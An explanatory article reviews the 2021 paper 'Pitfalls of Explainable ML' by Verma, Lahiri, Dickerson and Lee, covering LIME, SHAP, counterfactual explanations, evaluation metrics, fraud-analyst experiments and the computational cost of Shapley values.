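# "Pitfalls of Explainable ML: An Industry Perspective" (Verma, Lahiri, Dickerson and Lee, 2021)

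## The paper and the explanation methods it discusses

"Pitfalls of Explainable ML: An Industry Perspective" is a short 2021 paper about what keeps explanation methods for machine learning from working well in companies. Sahil Verma, Aditya Lahiri, John Dickerson and Su-In Lee list eight obstacles, which they call research challenges. Machine learning (ML) produces software that learns a rule from past cases, such as earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and applies it to new ones. The rule is often too complicated for anyone to read. Explainable ML is the field that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why such a system gave a particular output.

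Verma presented *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* as a contributed talk at a workshop of MLSys 2021, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, and the authors posted the text on the preprint server arXiv on 14 June 2021. The workshop was a one-day online meeting called the *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences*, or JOURNE. Its organisers wanted material that conference papers tend to leave out, such as failed projects and negative results. They also invited accounts of how hard it is to turn research ideas into industry applications, and the paper is roughly such an account. Short papers could run to about two pages. The organisers allowed one week between the deadline and their decisions, so any review must have been light.

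*Pitfalls of Explainable ML* draws on its authors' own experience working in startups, public companies, non-profits, financial technology and healthcare, and reports no interviews, data or experiments. An earlier project on the same subject, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), used interviews. The company Fiddler Labs led around twenty with teams that did not yet use explanation tools, and a second set covered how organisations had put such tools to work. Experience is decent evidence that a problem exists, but it can't show how common the problem is or which of the eight problems does the most damage.

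Verma and Dickerson both worked at Arthur, which the University of Maryland's *Featured Faculty* page describes as a firm that monitors machine-learning models for businesses. Verma was a research fellow there from June 2020 to September 2021, developing an explanation algorithm that companies could deploy, and Dickerson was the chief scientist. Such a firm has a commercial reason to want explanation more widely used. Lee, by contrast, co-created SHAP, one of the tools that the paper criticises, so the criticism of SHAP at least does not come from a rival.

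Verma went on to write a doctoral thesis, submitted in 2025 and published as *Towards Interpretable and Robust ML Systems* (2026). The workshop paper seems to have been a side product, since Verma's 2024 CV leaves it out of the publication list but lists another of Verma's papers on explanation as having more than 500 citations. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), a study by other researchers of how people respond to explanations, cites the workshop paper.

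### Black-box models, and explaining one prediction or all of them

Some models are inherently explainable, at least while they stay small, and need no separate explanation. A linear model multiplies each input, or feature, by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how changing one feature would affect the output. In a short decision tree, a person can follow the branches from the top to the answer. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that most people can't understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of significant features, even though they can inspect every weight.

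A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are both black boxes. Companies use them because they are often more accurate than simpler models. To explain one, an analyst usually applies a second method after training. The resulting post-hoc explanation may not match what the model does, and how closely it matches is called fidelity (or faithfulness).

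A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The two can differ sharply. Lee's group at the University of Washington built TreeExplainer, a tool for models made of decision trees, and used it on a model that predicts the risk of death. The Allen School's *Seeing the forest for the trees* reports that high blood protein had low importance across the model as a whole but was extremely important for some individuals. A doctor with only the global ranking would have had no reason to look at blood protein. The group also computed a local explanation for every patient in a dataset and combined them to explain the whole model.

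### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in that paper, stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to be able to run the black-box model, without knowing what is inside. It produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction.

The idea is that a complicated model may look simple close up. LIME starts from the case that needs explaining and generates many altered copies of it, for instance by deleting random words from a document. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with only a handful of features, to those outputs, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple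 model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \text{complexity}(g)$$

Here *f* is the black-box model and *z* ranges over the altered copies. The weight *w(z)* is larger for copies more like the original case, so the first part measures how badly *g* matches *f* near that case. The second part is a penalty that grows as *g* gets harder to read, for example because it uses more features. The method therefore makes an explicit trade-off between readability and fidelity, and it measures fidelity only near that one case.

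Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier they had trained to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that in one message it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy came partly from this accident of the dataset, which the test score did not reveal.

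### SHAP and the Shapley value

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that also compute feature attributions. They showed that LIME and several other methods all give each feature a number, and that these numbers add up to roughly the model's output. They then used game theory to determine the best way to choose the numbers.

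The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write *N* for the full set of employees and *v(S)* for the profit when only the group *S* turns up. What employee *i* adds to that group is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The amount varies with who else is there, so the Shapley value takes a weighted average over every group that *i* could join:

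$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the employees who arrive before *i* are exactly the members of *S*. An employee's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which profit rises when that employee arrives.

For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. But most models need a value for every input, so a feature can't simply be left out. A simple solution is to pick a reference case and give each "absent" feature the value it has in that case. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

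Take a lender whose model outputs 1 (refuse) only if the applicant's income is low *and* the applicant's debt is high, and outputs 0 (approve) otherwise. An applicant with low income and high debt applies, and the lender refuses. The reference person has neither feature. There are four combinations to run:

| Features taken from the applicant | Features taken from the reference person | Model output |
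| --- | --- | --- |
| none | income and debt | 0 |
| low income | debt | 0 |
| high debt | income | 0 |
| low income and high debt | none | 1 |

With two features, both weights in the formula equal 1/2. Low income adds nothing when it arrives first (0 − 0) and adds 1 when high debt is already there (1 − 0), so

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the same sum for debt also gives 1/2. Two of the properties that Sundararajan and Najmi list would have led to this answer without the formula. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference person's, which is 1. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that play interchangeable parts.

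The case for SHAP rests on properties like these. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive form satisfies three conditions together. Local accuracy requires the numbers to sum to the model's output for the case. Missingness requires a missing feature to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. LIME, with its usual settings, can violate local accuracy or consistency. The proof takes *v* as given, so someone still has to decide what stands in for an absent feature.

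In the original definition of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee set *v(S)* to the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. They average over the values the other features might take, rather than taking those values from a single reference person. This average is hard to compute when features depend on one another, as income and debt surely do, so they suggested a shortcut that ignores the dependence. The number of feature combinations also makes SHAP hard to compute. Two features give four combinations, but thirty give more than a billion, so practical versions estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weighting of the altered copies, so the two methods are more closely related than their descriptions suggest.

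### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and Wachter and colleagues think that a few varied ones will often help a person more than the single one with the smallest change.

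In the loan example, the lender would have approved the loan if either of two things had been different: the applicant's low income or their high debt.

The attribution of 1/2 and 1/2 does not contain that information. Suppose the lender used a harsher rule and refused anyone with low income *or* high debt. Against the same reference person, each feature now adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. But this applicant would have to fix both problems to get the loan. The two rules give identical attributions even though they require different changes from the applicant. SHAP is working as intended, since it was designed to divide up an output rather than give instructions, but an applicant could easily read "income: one half" as an instruction.

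Verma and Dickerson had a particular interest in counterfactuals. With Keegan Hines, they had applied for a patent on a way of generating them and had reviewed the research in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020), which the 2021 paper cites in support of the method. In an interview that Arthur published, Verma explained the method's appeal: "Because it's actionable!" Verma added that the suggested change has to be possible in the real world. A search for the smallest change to the input might produce impossible advice, such as becoming 17 months younger.

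### What the four authors claim

Verma, Lahiri, Dickerson and Lee start from the premise that explanations are central to making ML systems trustworthy and accountable. They argue that several neglected problems "serve as roadblocks to widespread adoption of explainable ML", and that researchers should work on them. They want explanation to be improved and used by more people. Most of their advice is for researchers, and the paper is not a manual for practitioners.

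The paper's eight numbered challenges are partly about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and partly about whether a company can run these methods in its products and whether the people who receive the explanations can use them. Accountability is a harder matter, because whether explanations support it is open to dispute.

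## How to tell whether an explanation is any good

A company that wants to explain its model has to pick a method, and Challenges 1, 2 and 5 are about why it has so little guidance. Challenge 1 is that explanation methods share no common language. Given the same table of customer data, one method produces if-then rules, another feature attributions and another a heat map. Verma and colleagues object that the choice falls to the end-user, who often has no technical training and has to base decisions on the result. They want researchers to develop a shared language, at least for each type of data, designed for non-technical people.

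A single format would be easier to learn, but it would lose information. A lender that gave everyone only attributions could not tell the loan applicant above whether to fix one problem or both.

Challenge 2 is that the field has no agreed metric for comparing explanation methods. The paper's example is xLIME, a variant of LIME that generates its explanations slightly differently. Researchers can measure which of the two is more faithful to the model, but Verma and colleagues know of no way to quantify which is more useful for a given purpose. The same is true of SHAP and its variants. Verma and colleagues don't propose a metric, but they point to counterfactual explanations as an area that already has good ones.

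Challenge 5 is the lack of a standard benchmark, meaning a shared set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring. Computer vision had ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and language processing had SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text. Verma and colleagues think both fields advanced quickly once they had such benchmarks, and they want one for explanation. They blame the slow progress on unclear metrics and the specialist knowledge needed to judge an explanation.

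ImageNet's creators could ask people to label a photograph of a dog as a dog, but nobody has a list of the correct explanations for a black-box model's predictions. Anyone building a benchmark for explanations therefore has to decide first what makes an explanation good, so Challenge 5 can't be solved before Challenge 2.

### Fidelity, robustness and usefulness

An explanation should be robust and useful as well as faithful to the model. Robustness is whether similar cases get similar explanations, and usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a real task. A method that gave low income as the reason for every refused loan would be perfectly robust, but wrong whenever the model had relied on something else. A faithful explanation can still be useless, for instance if it points a fraud analyst to a delivery address that the analyst always checks anyway. Verma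 and colleagues report that industry mostly measures fidelity, robustness and the precision of rules, and warn that these measures may not reflect usefulness.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into three kinds:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation tests explanations on the people who will use them, doing their real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
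- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses a simpler task and often ordinary people. The experimenter might show them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses, and computes a score.

The evaluation without people is the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Verma and colleagues slightly misstate this scheme. They write that the evaluation without people simulates human behaviour, which Doshi-Velez and Kim don't require, and that none of the three evaluations provides a quantitative metric for comparing techniques. But experiments with real users do produce numbers, such as how often the users were right and how long they took.

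### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reported an experiment of this kind three months before the workshop paper appeared online. An online retailer used a variant of a random forest to score each purchase for the risk of fraud, and human analysts reviewed the purchases that the model was unsure about. Three professional analysts worked through 1,300 of these. They first saw only the transaction data (200 cases), then the data and the model's score (200 cases). Finally, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a tool for tree-based models (300 cases per explainer). All the explanations listed six features in the same format. Half of the cases were frauds, far more than in practice.

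The analysts were most accurate but slowest when they had only the data, with 62% accuracy at about 60 seconds per case. Adding the score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51%, roughly chance level on balanced data. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, but that gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), including Jesus and three others from the first team, ran a new version of the experiment with the same three analysts. They used the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 cases per condition, and they let the analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two control conditions showed fake explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as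 the last two digits of an IP address.

They also measured money. Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value: a 50% chance of losing the sale, plus a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Letting a fraud through costs three times its value. With these weights,

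$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where *B* is the value of the legitimate purchases that the analysts block, *F* is the value of the frauds they let through, and *L* is the value of all the legitimate purchases. The 4 counts each purchase once and the future business three times. The team chose the weights after the experiment, from past transactions and conversations with the analysts, so they are rough.

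| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | PDR, 2022 (lower is better) | Seconds per case, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
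| with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though the improvement in PDR was not significant. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from analysts passing fewer cases to a senior colleague, because the 2022 times add ten minutes for each such case. No explanation method significantly improved PDR or accuracy over the score alone, and as a group the explanations made the analysts significantly slower.

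The analysts did about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones, although they noticed that the fakes were worse and reported less confidence and poorer information when they saw them. With LIME they felt sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score, but their decisions were no better. Asking people whether they like an explanation is evidently a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

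Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from the earlier ones, which seems overstated. They write that the first experiment found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. So neither experiment showed that explanations improve decisions once the analyst has the score. The experiments differed in the effect of the score itself. In 2021 the score seemed to lower accuracy, which left a loss for explanations to make up, and in 2022 there was no such loss.

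The fraud rate explains only part of this. In 2021 the analysts with data alone caught 36% of the frauds and blocked 16% of the legitimate purchases. With 15% fraud, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.85 × 0.84, or about 77%, almost exactly the 2022 result. But the same calculation for the 2021 analysts with the score gives 72%, while analysts with the score reached 82% in 2022, so their behaviour must have changed as well. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud do badly when half the cases are fraudulent. Chance is another possibility, since the 2021 comparison used only 200 cases per condition. So many things changed at once that nobody can tell which mattered most.

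Judging explanations by accuracy could also lead a retailer to choose the more expensive option. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst PDR, because they blocked fewer legitimate customers but let more frauds through. Those differences from the score alone were not significant, but they illustrate the risk of relying on accuracy.

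Three analysts is a small number, though they were the only ones available for this job. The result is decent evidence about this team and this task, but it can't show whether novices would benefit or whether analysts would learn to use explanations over months of feedback. The order of the stages was also fixed, so practice could have affected the comparisons. The estimates are imprecise too. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% confidence intervals for PDR of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP, which are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Martin and colleagues also replaced the analysts with machine-learning models trained to spot fraud from the same information, and again no explanation method improved on the score alone.

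### The metrics that Verma and colleagues praise

*Pitfalls of Explainable ML* cites the 2021 fraud experiment only as a source for the metrics that industry uses. This is strange, because the experiment measured usefulness and compared LIME with SHAP, which is very close to what Challenge 2 describes as missing. In partial defence, Verma and colleagues point out that experiments with people take money and expertise that many teams lack, so the main thing they find missing is an inexpensive metric that predicts usefulness. But the paper would have been stronger if it had said that such an experiment was possible and that, when first tried, it found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods.

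The paper's treatment of counterfactuals is harder to defend. It recommends counterfactual metrics as a way "to judge the usefulness of an explanation" and as good targets for algorithms to optimise. The usual metrics are validity (does the suggested change flip the decision?), proximity (how small is the change?), sparsity (how few features does it touch?) and plausibility (does the altered case resemble real data?). A computer can calculate all of these without asking anyone. Verma and colleagues had just objected that fidelity can be measured but may not reflect usefulness, and the same objection applies to these metrics.

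Later experiments support this, with some limits. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers pairs of suggestions for a refused loan applicant and asked which was more acceptable. The workers chose the one with the better proximity score only about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One worker would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan, a preference that standard distance formulas don't account for. The researchers chose pairs where proximity conflicted with a second metric, so agreement might be higher on ordinary pairs.

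Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The ratings correlated mostly weakly with seven standard metrics, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining more metrics didn't reliably help. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could have detected only strong relationships, but a metric that stands in for human judgement ought to have a strong one. Both experiments measured opinions rather than performance, and the fraud analysts' opinions were a bad guide to their performance. The experiments therefore undermine the claim that these metrics capture what people want, but whether the metrics track usefulness remains largely untested. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, still scores counterfactuals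 on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

### When explanation methods disagree

If a company can't measure which explanation is better, how often the methods disagree matters. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes the 84% to a "large practitioner study", but the study interviewed only 25 people.

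The data scientists cared mainly about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

They then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Agreement in the 2021 fraud experiment fell in between. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. All these methods produce feature attributions, so the shared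 language of Challenge 1 would not have removed the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is harmless, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and 24 of the 25 data scientists knew that the raw numbers weren't comparable. The problem is how people choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and practitioners. Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 33% concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an explanation. LIME exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier because "Posting" was an absurd reason to call a message atheist, and someone who trusted only sensible-looking explanations could have rejected that one.

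Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents (12 of 14) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve disagreements or had no idea how to resolve them. The other two suggested measuring something like fidelity. This is enough to show that the problem exists, and a company with something to hide could exploit it, but 14 people are too few to estimate reliably how common it is.

Dickerson later co-wrote *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which describes a way of training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

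### Benchmarks and metrics since 2021

The most direct answer to Challenge 5 is *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an open benchmark with public leaderboards, eight datasets, six attribution methods and eleven metrics for fidelity, stability and fairness. Fairness here means that explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. Neural networks come with no correct explanations to compare against, so the benchmark also includes simple models whose workings anyone can read.

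On a simple model of home-equity credit, SHAP scored 0.195 for feature agreement, compared with 0.149 for random explanations and 0.910 for LIME. The benchmark treats the model's weights as the correct answer, but SHAP isn't designed to report them. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average, so an applicant with exactly average income gets zero for income, however large its weight. SHAP also came close to random on a test that nudges the top features and records how far the prediction moves. That test favours methods that report weights too, since the effect of a nudge in a linear model depends only on the weight. The leaderboard partly ranks methods by whether they measure what its designers had in mind, and it doesn't measure usefulness.

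Researchers have since built many more benchmarks, and the shortage that Verma and colleagues described has become a surplus. One of them, LATEC, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites it as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. Small technical choices can also change the winner:

- Two popular fidelity metrics delete or insert parts of an image, so someone has to decide what a deleted part looks like. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that this choice heavily affects the ranking of methods. SHAP has the same difficulty with absent features.
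- Some metrics count a feature as important only above a certain threshold. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), moving the threshold was enough to reverse rankings.
- A metric can reward a method for its own definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that if the test is whether attributions add up to the change in output, methods designed to add up pass automatically.

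*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) concludes that nobody can reliably compare methods tested in different papers, because researchers make these choices differently. The call for an ImageNet was meant to make such comparisons possible.

The problem may go deeper than untidy practice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common fidelity metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are easy to compute by hand. Let *s(x)* be the model's output for the applicant and *R* the set of features that the explanation names. Sufficiency asks how much the output drops if only *R* remains, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness asks how much it drops if *R* is removed, and a large drop is good:

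$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

The harsher lender from the earlier example refuses anyone with low income *or* high debt. Suppose an applicant has both, and the explanation for the refusal is "low income". If we keep the low income and replace the debt with the reference person's, the lender still refuses, so the drop is 0, a perfect score for sufficiency. If we instead replace the income and keep the debt, the lender still refuses and the drop is again 0, but this is the worst score for comprehensiveness. For the lender who refuses only when both problems are present, the same explanation gets the worst score for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness. The metrics disagree because sufficiency tests whether low income was enough for the refusal, while comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal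 depended on it.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete specification, which people have to complete for each use. They applied this to the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure and left others open. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, the "single representative metric" whose absence Verma and colleagues regret is the wrong goal, and a company should first decide what it needs the explanation to establish.

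Testing explanations on people would avoid some of these puzzles, but few researchers do it. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128 (0.7%) included a study with people. Their keyword search must have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

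## Whether companies can run explanations and people can act on them

Challenge 4 is that companies often can't run their chosen explanation method at the scale they need, perhaps for millions of customers. Verma and colleagues report that the open-source versions of LIME and SHAP are too inefficient for the amounts of data that banks and hospitals hold. Most explanation tools also don't support models built with systems such as PySpark, which spread the work over many computers. Companies struggle, too, to produce a local explanation quickly enough to show it to a user.

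### The cost of exact Shapley values

With thirty features, the Shapley formula covers 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A model that makes a million predictions a second would need 18 minutes to run them all for one applicant and one reference person. Averaging over 100 reference people would take 30 hours, and every extra feature doubles the time.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out when an algorithm can avoid listing all the combinations. They proved that if the features are independent of one another, computing exact SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. The SHAP values add up to the gap between this applicant's output and the average output, so anyone who has the values can work out the average. An algorithm can also get the SHAP values from averages, because the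 weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features a combination contains. With 30 features, it therefore needs only 30 totals, one for each size from 0 to 29. It can find these by computing the model's average output under 30 different assumptions about how common each feature value is, then solving the resulting equations.

The average output of a linear regression is easy to compute by plugging in the average of each feature. For a decision tree, one multiplies each leaf's output by the probability of reaching it and adds the results. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so its average output is easy to compute too. Logistic regression is much harder, because it passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact SHAP values for logistic regression, and for neural networks built from the same curve,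 are #P-hard, which means they are at least as hard to compute as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has a fast general algorithm for such problems.

Verma and colleagues cite this result, calling it "NP-hardness" (a slightly different term), but they don't mention that it also shows the values are easy to compute for trees and forests when features are independent. The result also concerns exact values in the worst case, and a company may be happy with an estimate. A lender that uses logistic regression can also avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability, because the weighted sum is a linear model.

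### Faster methods for tree models

Lee's own group had published TreeExplainer, a fast exact method for tree models, in 2019. It cut the computing time from exponential to polynomial. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data with reasonable precision, and over three years to measure how pairs of features interact. Verma and colleagues cite this paper for its metrics and its way of combining local explanations but don't mention the fast algorithm. The omission is serious because tree models were the most popular non-linear models in use and did especially well on tables of individually meaningful features, the kind of data many banks and hospitals have.

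*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives an example that shows why Shapley values are easier to compute for trees. A patient is 35, with a sugar level of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The reference patient is 60, with sugar of 80 and cholesterol of 180. One path through the tree requires an age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210, and leads to a leaf with the value 4. The model reaches this leaf only if it uses the patient's age and the reference patient's sugar. Cholesterol makes no difference, because both patients pass that test. Suppose the reference patient's values are replaced with the patient's one at a time. Replacing age adds 4 if it happens before sugar is replaced and nothing if it happens after, so age gets a Shapley value of 2, the average over the two orders. Replacing sugar removes the 4 if age has already been replaced and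 otherwise changes nothing, so sugar gets −2. Cholesterol gets 0. The algorithm does this for every leaf and adds up the results, without listing every combination of features.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to explaining tree models. Nadel and Wettenstein's program, WOODELF, explained 3 million cases against 5 million reference cases, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the method to deep trees.

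The fast methods solve an easier problem than the one in SHAP's original definition. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features depend on one another, exact SHAP values are hard to compute even for a model that just outputs one of its features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that TreeExplainer's algorithm typically computes the variant that ignores this dependence. It may therefore run the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job.

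Marzouk and colleagues also found that this easier variant is fast to compute when a group of trees outputs a score, but hard when the trees vote on a class. A lender may therefore be able to explain an applicant's risk score exactly, but not the trees' majority vote to refuse. For neural networks, even the simplest variant, with a single reference case, is hard to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) reports an exception for binarized networks, a restricted type, if their width and number of connections stay within fixed limits. Companies that use ordinary neural networks still have to estimate these explanations.

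Many global explanations are also slow to compute, because they usually require explaining every case and then combining the results. At one second per explanation, a bank with 10 million customers would need 116 days on one machine. Explaining a random sample is enough to estimate an average, but it might miss rare cases, such as the few patients for whom blood protein was extremely important. Verma and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on how one combines the local explanations. If a feature raises the risk by 0.5 for half the customers and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, its average effect is 0, but the average size of its effect, ignoring direction, is 0.5.

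More computing power doesn't solve every problem of scale either. One company in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* analysed videos of drivers' faces and wanted to know why its model wrongly detected smiles. Engineers could study the heat maps for one video, but they found no meaningful way to combine them across 100 million frames. An insurer tried to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and when it did finish, many of the influential drivers were outliers.

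### What a developer can do with an explanation

Challenge 3 is that developers have no established procedure for using explanations to debug or monitor a model. Challenge 6 is that people can rarely tell from an explanation what to do next. Verma and colleagues give three examples.

In the first, a model classifies a box as a car, and the explanation highlights the sides of the box. The developer knows which part of the image influenced the model but not what to change. Adding photographs of boxes to the training data might help, or the model might need a different design.

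In the second, the model recognises a truck mainly by its driver, probably because most trucks in the training photographs had drivers. The company that analysed drivers' faces had a similar problem. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, since people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. An explanation can expose such a fault, but the company's remedy was to train separate models to detect signs such as yawns and closed eyes, and combine them in a simple model of drowsiness. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had published a more direct remedy, which constrains a model's explanations during training so that a person can steer the model away from the wrong evidence.

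In the third example, a model labels a person with a good credit history high-risk, and the explanation gives the high credit score as the reason. Verma and colleagues ask how a developer could make the model follow the intuitive rule that such people are low-risk. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, had already reported a partial answer. One team used shape constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a feature rises, so it could guarantee to users that a higher exam score would never count against anyone. A lender could do the same with credit scores. Someone with an excellent score could still be labeled high-risk because of enormous debts, but in that case the label might be right.

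The same practitioner said that when a constraint made the model less accurate, the team lacked good tools for finding out why, which supports Challenge 3. Another practitioner warned that some of a client's firm expectations turn out to be "superstition", so a developer shouldn't automatically impose them on the model.

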